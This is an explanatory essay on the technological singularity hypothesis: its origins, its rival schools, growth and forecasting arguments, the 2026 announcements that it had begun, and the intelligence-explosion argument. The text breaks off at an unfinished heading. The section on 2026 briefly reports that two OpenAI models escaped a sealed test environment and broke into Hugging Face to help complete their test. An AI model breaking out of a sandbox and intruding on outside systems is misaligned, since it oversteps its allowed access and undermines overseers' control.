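# The technological singularity: the hypothesis, the arguments about it, and its link to time travel

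## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that earlier ways of living and of predicting the future no longer work. In most versions of the idea, the main cause is artificial intelligence (AI). Machines that are better than people at research would build still better machines, and discoveries would come faster than people could understand them. Writers have linked the singularity to immortality, human extinction and even time travel. In 2026 several leaders of technology companies announced that it had begun, but they did not all mean the same thing by it, nor did the people who contradicted them.

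A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every intellectual domain. Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. People may take part in this loop, and it does not necessarily speed up progress. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. These do not have to occur together. For example, human researchers might reach superintelligence slowly, through ordinary work, without an intelligence explosion.

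### Origins of the idea

The word "singularity" entered the subject through a 1958 tribute by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam to his colleague John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and its effects on human life. In his paraphrase, von Neumann said the acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in the form we know. The remark does not mention thinking machines.

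In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

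Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected Good's machine with von Neumann's word "singularity". In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he likened the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, gave the idea its standard form. In it, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

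Vinge thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. He thought this intelligence could arise in several ways, including the familiar one of a lone machine improving itself. Computers might "wake up", as might large networks together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He suspected that building on people would be easier than pure AI.

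He also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, hardware progress would level off early in the twenty-first century, because nobody could automate the design work needed to sustain it. The result would look like a golden age, with very powerful computers that never became conscious, but progress would end.

The idea reached a much larger public in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Like Vinge, he tied the singularity to machine intelligence overtaking ours. He added that people would escape the limits of their biology by merging with computers, through nanotechnology and links between brain and machine (Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merger around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the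 singularity is already here*). He based these dates on long-running trends in technology, chiefly in computing.

### Three claims under one name

Within two years of Kurzweil's book, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, complained that people were mashing several different ideas together into "Singularity paste". In a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he had co-founded, he sorted the ideas into three schools and separated each school's modest core claim from its strong one. The distinction between core and strong claims is the most useful part of his scheme.

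Yudkowsky called the first school accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological progress makes further progress faster, but people intuitively expect the coming decades to bring roughly as much change as the last few did, so they expect too little. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict the dates of future inventions, including AI. He placed Kurzweil in this school.

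Vinge's school is called the event horizon. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. The core claim is that once technology improves on those brains, the future becomes different in kind and much stranger than a world with better gadgets. The strong claim is that the future after that point would be absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent. In the same way, knowing where Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would move requires playing chess at its level.

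The third school, the intelligence explosion, is Good's, and Yudkowsky counted himself in it. Intelligence has always been the source of technology, so if technology can significantly raise intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. In the strong version, this works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, one initial improvement would lead to ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process would die out. Above 1, it would keep growing. Yudkowsky thought progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and would produce minds orders of magnitude more powerful than ours before physical limits stopped it.

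The three core claims support one another, and a person can consistently hold all of them, but the strong versions conflict. Kurzweil expects human-level AI around 2029 and makes forecasts for as late as 2045. Vinge thought that better-than-human minds would follow soon after human-level ones, so if human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil's forecasts for the 2040s fall beyond the horizon past which Vinge thought prediction would fail. Someone who holds the strong intelligence-explosion view would object instead that sixteen years is far too slow. Yudkowsky made the same point about predictions for 2099. Extending Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years) to that year assumes that superhuman engineers will progress at the same pace as human ones, and that we can guess what they will do.

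Good's school and Vinge's are also in tension, because Good's predicts a rapid climb to superintelligence that stops only at physical limits, while Vinge's holds that we can't predict what happens in that period.

The absolute form of the horizon claim looks overstated. An amateur cannot predict Deep Blue's next move but can safely bet that Deep Blue will win, so people who cannot predict a superior mind's choices may still be able to predict the outcome. Vinge did not hold to the absolute form himself. He wrote that he had only analogies to offer about the time after the singularity, but he went on to discuss possible human extinction, a continuing demand for human-grade automation, and minds that copy and merge parts of themselves. In practice, he defended something closer to the core claim. Kurzweil also wrote that it is difficult to see past the singularity, so neither man fits entirely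 within the school named after him.

### Infinite quantities and breaks in history

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, often because its value goes to infinity. For example, the quantity 1/(10 − t), where t is the time in years, starts at 0.1 and reaches 1 after nine years. It reaches 10 about five weeks before the ten-year mark and 100 about four days before it. At exactly ten years it has no finite value. A finite-time singularity is one like this, where the modelled quantity goes to infinity at a definite date.

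A quantity that grows exponentially is finite at every date. If it doubles every year, it is about a thousand times larger after ten years and about a million times larger after twenty, but its percentage growth rate stays the same. The smooth exponentials of the accelerating-change school therefore contain no singularity in the mathematical sense. A singularity requires super-exponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising without limit, though some quantities that grow this way still remain finite at every date.

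In the historical sense, which von Neumann's remark conveys, a singularity is a break in human affairs. Such a break does not require anything to become infinite. The rise of humankind, Vinge's favourite comparison, transformed life on Earth while everything about it stayed finite. An infinity in a model also does not establish that history will break. The number of computers or inventions cannot be infinite, so the model must fail before the date at which it predicts infinity. Physicists treat their own singularities similarly. General relativity gives infinite density at the centre of a black hole, and most physicists take that as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. Vinge's description of the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded" is close to this usage.

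An event horizon, by contrast, is the boundary around a black hole. No light or signal from inside it can escape. The horizon school is about what outsiders cannot see, so Yudkowsky's label suits it rather better than "singularity" does.

### How fast, and how far

Versions of the hypothesis also differ in strength. At the weak end, AI brings a marked and lasting speed-up in science and the economy. People might struggle to keep pace, but they would remain in charge and could still follow many trends. At the strong end, minds vastly beyond the human appear within months or less of the first superhuman one. Vinge's version is near the strong end. He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first awakening, and he expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers responsible. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took nearly the opposite view in a June 2025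 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", which Quiroz-Gutierrez reports as describing a gradual transformation in which each new capability becomes routine.

Vinge used "weak" and "strong" for a different distinction, between kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind would be of human quality but run very fast. At a million times human speed, it would have about 2,700 years to think for each day that passed outside. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in quality, in a way Vinge found hard to specify. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of living as a dog, would ever reach a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was limited to the weak kind.

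The two distinctions are independent. A large population of fast, human-level researchers could conceivably transform the world in months, while a mind of a wholly new quality might take decades to have much effect. Evidence for the weak version is also much easier to find. One year of unusual growth can support the view that a speed-up has started, though it takes longer to learn whether it lasts. The same year provides very little evidence about minds beyond ours, or about what happens in the months after they appear.

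### The announcements of 2026

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival AI business, said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity", according to Kahn. In the spring Patrick Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe with his brother John, opened the firm's conference by giving the event a date. In the transcript of *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), he tells Altman that they had "kind of arbitrarily decided" it started on January 1st, which made that day, April 29th, day 119. Altman replied that it did feel like "the takeoff" and that the date was a reasonable enough guess. Collison's reason was that the curves in Stripe's business figures had changed shape around the turn of the year and "went parabolic". (Taken literally this is the wrong word, as a parabola eventually falls behind any exponential.)

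Altman went further in July, saying on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him adding that this was the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about, not very seriously, at the lunch table. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during an internal test of their hacking ability, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for material that would help them complete the test. Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about recent advances, including this incident. ABC News took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself, but he doesn't define the singularity in the remarks it quotes, and his earlier essay had described something gentler.

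In August, the Collisons wrote to Stripe's investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1st and that the company had operated on that basis since. They granted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Primack and Lawler (2026) report in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* that the brothers meant a major inflection point in long-term trends. Stripe's figures fit a change of trend. Revenue rose 41% year on year in the first half of 2026, and Kahn adds that new sign-ups rose 50%, the largest jump in the company's history. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. These figures cover new firms and online payments, so they are evidence about acceleration but have no direct bearing on superhuman minds.

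It also resembles a definition that Yudkowsky had rejected. An old document of the Extropians, a futurist movement, defined the singularity as the "Inflection Point", the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. The Collisons meant an upward bend rather than a peak, but Yudkowsky's objection still applies. Until someone explains what caused it and what will follow, a point on a curve lacks the premises and conclusion that a school of thought needs.

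Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued that "the singularity is here" in a talk to economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on October 17th. *Import AI 477* (2026), which he published two days later as the text of the talk, defines the singularity as AI systems drastically increasing the pace of scientific and technical progress until people find it hard to keep up. His evidence was that AI had begun to work at the frontier of science. He cited its part in solutions to the Jacobian conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. He also cited viruses that researchers had used AI to design from scratch and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. OpenAI added similar evidence that month when it released 722 AI-written mathematical papers addressing over 370 outstanding problems.

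Clark quoted Vinge in support, but his own definition leaves out what Vinge thought essential, that greater-than-human intelligence drives the progress. Clark's definition requires only that AI make progress much faster, which very capable tools in human hands might do. He is also more measured in his introduction to the published text than the headline is, and places the world in the "early stages" of the singularity. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, was more cautious still. Kahn reports that he told a Stanford University podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that the steepest part is still ahead.

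### The reply from Sydney

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney answered Altman within a week in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They hold that the term has a precise meaning, which they take from Vinge. It requires that the system improve itself repeatedly and that machine intelligence exceed human intelligence. They argue that current AI meets neither requirement.

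Riemer and Peter argue that a language model doesn't improve itself, because its weights, the billions of internal numbers that training sets, no longer change by the time anyone uses it. The model that broke into Hugging Face therefore learned nothing from the break-in. Making a smarter model takes another training run, with human-curated data, tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of energy. Riemer and Peter accept that models generate training data and write code that improves the software around them, but say that people start and run the process. They add that the models have no goals of their own. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group similarly told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the OpenAI models were pursuing a task that people had set, and that the company could still shut them down.

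They deny that human and artificial intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. Human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs and learns continuously by acting in the world. AI far exceeds people at some tasks but fails at others that any child can do, so the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute".

Riemer and Peter are correct about frozen weights, but this weakens the hypothesis less than they suggest. Good's machine designs another machine rather than rewriting itself while it runs. A model whose weights never change can still help build its successor, and what Riemer and Peter concede about training data and code is some of that help. Their objection still holds in that people remain involved. This counts heavily against the view that machines already improve themselves unaided, but much less against the claim that AI is speeding up its own development.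 That claim depends on how much of the work the machines do and on whether each round of development makes the next one shorter.

Without a common scale of intelligence, it is unclear what it means for machines to "pass" us. Good's definition avoids this problem because it requires a machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities, and each activity can be compared separately. For applying that definition, the more useful part of the Sydney argument is its observation that AI still fails at some things people find easy. If that observation is right, Good's machine did not exist in July 2026, and Altman was wrong if he meant that it did.

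Neither objection applies to the weaker claim that the Collisons made in August and Clark in October. A frozen, goalless, uneven system can still speed up science and business, and Riemer and Peter themselves say that AI is reshaping how a great deal of work gets done. They could fairly reply that calling this acceleration "the singularity" exploits the word's more dramatic meanings. Vinge would probably have agreed, given what he wrote about technical riches without superhuman minds.

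The people who announced the singularity still act as if prediction is possible. Clark called his lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" and used it to tell officials what to expect in the coming years. In his April conversation with Collison, Altman said OpenAI had signed twenty-year agreements for power and land.

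## Past acceleration and the dates predicted from it

Most people who have predicted a date for the singularity did so by extrapolating from history. Technology, population and wealth have all grown faster over the long run, so extending a curve fitted to the past should show roughly when change will become too fast for people to follow. This argument depends on a sound measure of the pace of change and some reason to expect the old pattern to continue, but it doesn't require a theory of how machines would improve themselves.

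### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the argument its best-known form. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and holds that both speed up through positive feedback, because the methods produced at one stage are used to create the next, so each stage takes less time. He also describes a second feedback, in which a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more investment, which raises its growth rate. In his account, a paradigm, meaning a basic approach such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, gives exponential growth until engineers exhaust it, and then another paradigm takes over.

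His best evidence comes from computing, where anyone can check the figures. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century, from electromechanical devices through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. By his figures, that speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

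The law also covers technology other than computers. Kurzweil holds that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives about that total: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is nearer 15,000. The difference hardly matters, because nobody has a unit for measuring progress.

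### Milestones on a chart

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) charted the major events of biology and technology to show that progress as a whole is accelerating. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, from a wait of two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells to one of fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

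The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil's choice of events was arbitrary. Some of the choices are odd. For example, Kurzweil counts the telephone, electricity and radio as one event, but the computer and the personal computer as two. He had already responded to this kind of objection in the book by combining fifteen lists of key events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. Plotted together, the events formed a thicker line that ran in the same direction.

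This shows that Kurzweil's own selection did not produce the trend. However, the fifteen lists are less independent than their number suggests, because two are attributed to the physicist Theodore Modis. The compilers also all lived at about the same time, and people tend to know the recent past in more detail than the distant past.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, pointed out in 2006 that Kurzweil's chart puts the singularity at "now" in whatever year somebody draws it. On Kurzweil's axes, a straight line of this slope means that the wait for the next event is always about the same fraction of the time left until the present, so the waits shrink to nothing at the present. Such a line is easy to produce by accident. Suppose a historian picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. Her points will form a perfectly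 straight line simply because she picked events further apart the further back she went.

The 14 milestones listed in Modis (2026), *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, allow a check on real dates. The gap between agriculture and the next milestone is 46% of the time from agriculture to the year 2000. For writing and classical thought, the figures are 53% and 44%. With an end date of 1520, just after the Renaissance milestone, the three figures are 48%, 59% and 55%. Someone in 1520 with the same list could have drawn much the same line and concluded that the singularity was due in 1520.

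The logarithmic scales are part of the reason. On an axis that runs back billions of years, moving the endpoint by five centuries barely shifts the older points, and an error of a factor of two is hard to see. Almost all the information about a predicted date therefore comes from the last few milestones, which are the hardest to judge because their consequences are still unfolding.

### Exponentials and S-curves

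Modis started from much the same milestones as Kurzweil and reached the opposite conclusion. Many growth processes follow an S-curve (the logistic curve is the standard example), which is nearly impossible to tell from an exponential at first, rises fastest at its midpoint and then levels off. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an exponential often turns out to be the beginning of a larger S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm runs out but thinks that a succession of them adds up to lasting exponential growth, whereas Modis thinks that the whole succession is a single S-curve and that we are near its middle.

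To fit a curve to the milestones, Modis needed a number for each one. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the wait until the next one, and he assumes that all the major milestones are equally important. The added complexity is then inversely proportional to the wait. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he fitted both kinds of curve to 27 such values. They fitted about equally well except at the most recent point, where the exponential was too high.

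The exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with the gaps roughly halving each time, so that an unlimited number would follow almost at once. The S-curve predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis found nothing in the previous 25 years comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and he took this as evidence for the S-curve. In an earlier critique, he had calculated that the exponential implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century.

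Modis had claimed that no milestone had appeared, but in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) he counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as one, comparable to the Internet. This was ten years earlier than his S-curve predicted, and he has moved his predicted date for the next milestone from 2078 to about 2050. The exponential curve was also inaccurate. It predicted five milestones by 2021, but Modis counts only the one in 2023.

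Modis kept the S-curve but refitted it to human milestones only, from the domestication of fire onwards. It still peaks at about the present, and the fit is very close (an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect). But the curve has three adjustable constants fitted to thirteen points, and by his own account everything before the Renaissance follows a plain exponential. The bend depends mostly on the last three intervals between milestones, which are 46, 46 and 28 years. AI is not among the fitted points, because his formula can't give its value until the next milestone arrives. If that milestone came in 2030, AI's value would be nearly four times the peak of his curve.

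Modis also uses a comparison from physics. When cream mixes into coffee, the pattern is simple at first, then intricate, then simple again, and he expects societies to become more complex and then simpler in the same way. But a society takes in energy from outside, while a cup of coffee left alone is nearly a closed system, so the comparison gives little reason to expect complexity to peak at any particular time.

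### Population and economic output

Population growth can measure acceleration without depending on a choice of milestones. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer used estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Over most of that time, the growth rate rose with the number of people. Growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from then until 1600. In the 1960s it was 2%.

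Kremer explains this with two assumptions. The first is that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population. An invention takes no more work to make when more people use it, so doubling the population doubles the rate at which everyone's technology improves. The second is that for most of history the available technology limited the population, so better technology soon led to more people. Together, these assumptions create a feedback loop in which the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the population grows faster than exponentially. Across the 37 periods in his data, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

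He also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced further, and by 1500 the ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars, and then mainland Australia. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the bone needle, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Five regions are a small sample, however, and they also differed in their plants, animals and climate.

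The figures for dates before 200 BC are rough because they rest on archaeology and anthropology. But Kremer got similar results from three other sets of estimates, and an error would have to be extraordinary to create a rise of more than two-thousandfold. These numbers are much stronger evidence of long-run acceleration than any chart of milestones.

The relationship has not held since the 1960s, when the population growth rate peaked and then fell while the population kept rising. For today's population of a little over eight billion, Kremer's simple line would give growth of more than 4% a year, but the actual rate is below 1%. In a fuller version of his model, which allows for this decline, people eventually have fewer children as they become richer, so better technology no longer produces more inventors.

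In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve and concluded that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Kremer presumed they were joking. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes a very similar curve for the growth of complexity on Earth over billions of years, with its singular point near 2027. But it finds no reason to expect an enormous acceleration there, and treats the point as a turning point in the trend.

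Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes past growth as a series of steps rather than the single accelerating curve that others see. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, later revised) models two million years of world output as a handful of growth modes, each with a steady doubling time. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives rounded doubling times of about 250,000 years for the hunting economy, 900 for the farming economy and 15 for the industrial economy. Growth sped up about 250-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. He wrote that after another jump of that size, the economy would double in between a week and a month. He thought the most likely cause was machines able to do most human mental work, because human time is scarce in every part of the economy.

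The arithmetic in the article is not quite right. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. The shorter range matches his preferred model in the earlier paper, in which the industrial mode has a doubling time of only 6.3 years and the world is still partway through the transition to it. On that model, growth should have kept climbing towards about 12% a year, but it has stayed at around 3%. His other model fits the past almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and it allows the next doubling time to be anywhere from about 18 days to four years.

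The start date of the next mode is even less certain. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and seven times under farming, and by 2008 it had doubled ten times under industry, so by that comparison a transition was already overdue. Hanson also considered the sixteen doublings of animal brain size before humans appeared, which gave a date of about 2075. Two or three transitions are very few to base a rule on, and the early data are thin. Prehistoric output is calculated from population on the assumption that income per person hardly changed, and the figures before 10,000 BC come from only two estimates.

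Hanson tried fitting a single accelerating curve. It had an average error of 10% and went to infinity in 2004, though it had fewer constants to adjust. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats as undisputed that growth has been dramatically faster since the Industrial Revolution than before, but leaves open whether it accelerated continuously or switched to a new mode. Either way, growth rates have changed enormously in the past, so today's rate is not a natural limit. This supports the singularity hypothesis but doesn't predict when a singularity would happen.

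### Growth since 1970

If the overall rate of progress had doubled every decade, as Kurzweil's law requires, it would have risen 32-fold between 1970 and 2020. Economic statistics show no such increase. The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that productivity in the United States grew more slowly after 1970 than in the half-century before, apart from a revival around 2000. World output grew fairly steadily between 1950 and 2003, according to the figures Hanson used in IEEE Spectrum, and no particular technology had much visible effect on its growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* likewise describes growth as roughly constant since 1900.

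Kurzweil's defenders can fairly reply that economic output is a poor measure of technology, because it misses most of the value of free services and because firms may take decades to reorganise around an invention. But if a 32-fold speed-up can have no visible effect on the broadest measure of what people produce, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the law.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, still takes the possibility of explosive growth seriously. In many economic models, growth accelerates again once machines can substitute very effectively for workers. An economy can then use its output to build more machines, which produce more output, without first needing wealth to increase the population and so the number of inventors. In a review published under its old name, the funder adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation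 such as the European Enlightenment, and that it is impossible to be sure whether this one will. These are reasonable grounds for keeping an open mind, but they depend on what AI might do, which the historical curve cannot show. Any recent speed-up inside AI companies is too new to appear in long-run figures.

### The record of predicted dates

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, helped establish the usual way of predicting a date. The forecaster estimates how many calculations the human brain performs each second, extends the trend in the price of computing, and finds the year in which a machine should match that number. Vinge relied mainly on the same hardware trend in 1993. Good's earlier forecast was a personal judgement about what researchers would achieve.

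| Forecaster | Prediction | Basis | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century | Personal judgement | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computing power for human-level AI before 2010 | Brain estimate and hardware trend | Hardware arrived; human-level AI did not come with it |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Mainly hardware trend | Four years left |
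| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI by 2040, far beyond human by 2050 | Revision of his earlier forecast | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity in 2045 | Hardware trend and brain scanning | Open |

Moravec's first forecast shows the weakness of predicting dates from computing speed. He estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion calculations a second. Supercomputers passed that figure in the early 2000s without producing anything like a human mind, which also required software that nobody had yet worked out.

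Kurzweil tried to deal with this by forecasting software too. He thought supercomputers would match the brain's computing power by 2010 and personal computers by about 2020, and that brain scans would yield effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He then expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. He chose 2045 for the singularity because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

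Kurzweil's intermediate predictions have fared rather badly. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, but a $700 graphics card in 2020 performed only about 3 × 10¹³ by the standard count. Neuroscientists still lack the detailed understanding of every brain region that he expected by about 2025. Language models have nevertheless done well, with little help from brain scanning. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations took one of OpenAI's models for the human 73% of the time. A long test with expert judges would be harder, but the 2029 date looks much more plausible than the reasoning behind it. The evidence so far has little bearing on the 2045 date, which depends on sixteen more years of growth at rates that hardware has not sustained.

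The period Vinge predicted also hasn't ended yet. Even when it does, people may disagree about whether he was right, because AI's abilities are so uneven that the answer depends on how they define greater-than-human intelligence.

### What researchers expect

Surveys draw on the judgement of many specialists rather than one forecaster's curve, but the answers depend heavily on the question. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports polls that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Their 170 respondents came from two conferences, a Greek AI association and a list of the most-cited AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom asked them when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming no major disruption to science. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.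 The mean date for 50% was 2081, because some people gave very late years. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow within about thirty years.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest later surveys, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews their results. In 2022, the median date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2060. A year later, when 2,778 researchers answered, it was 2047, thirteen years earlier. The review defines the term in Müller and Bostrom's words, but Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition, asking when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

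The 2023 survey also asked some researchers when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median date was about 69 years later than the one for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The large gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and were reacting to the wording. The review adds that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to enter the field, and so to take part in surveys of it.

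In a newer panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, the median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". Asked whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by that year, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% and another quarter only 30%. By October 2026 AI had helped solve one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The more doubtful experts were evidently too cautious about mathematics, though this is weaker evidence about the many jobs that involve physical work or dealing with people. The 2047 median is three years older than that result, and the same researchers might well give a different date now.

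## The argument for an intelligence explosion

According to the argument for an intelligence explosion, progress will speed up again because machines will take over the work of designing machines. This is a causal explanation, which a curve fitted to the past doesn't provide. Because the argument doesn't rely on a historical trend, the steady growth of the world economy since 1970 doesn't refute it. Most of the disagreement is about its assumptions on how much each improvement in AI helps with the next one.

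### Good's reasoning

Good's ultraintelligent machine is better than people at designing machines. People designed it, so it can design a machine better than itself. The second machine can design better machines than the first could, and so on. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

An intelligence explosion doesn't follow from these steps alone, because they leave open how large the improvements are and how long each one takes. Suppose the first machine builds one that is 10% more intelligent, that machine builds one 5% more intelligent than itself, and the gains keep halving. Every machine improves on its predecessor, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Good's premises also hold if every gain is 10%, but then the forty-ninth successor is over a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine.

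The first step of the argument also has a gap, because Good compared his machine with a single person, whereas large teams build AI using specialised tools and decades of shared knowledge. A machine could outperform every individual researcher and still make slower progress than the whole field.

The usual answer is that a company can run many copies of a machine. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI matched experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, the computers available to one leading company could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, are among the paper's co-authors, as are Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

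### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

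1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers allows more time for this than most defenders of the singularity do. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a decision not to go ahead. He doesn't count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be nearly empty (there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it). If machines lack the ability to design better machines, for example, the argument fails.

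Chalmers offers two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should produce it faster. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, reply that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by judging intelligence purely by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

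In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. AI has advanced so much since then that most of the dispute now concerns the other two premises.

### A method that can be extended

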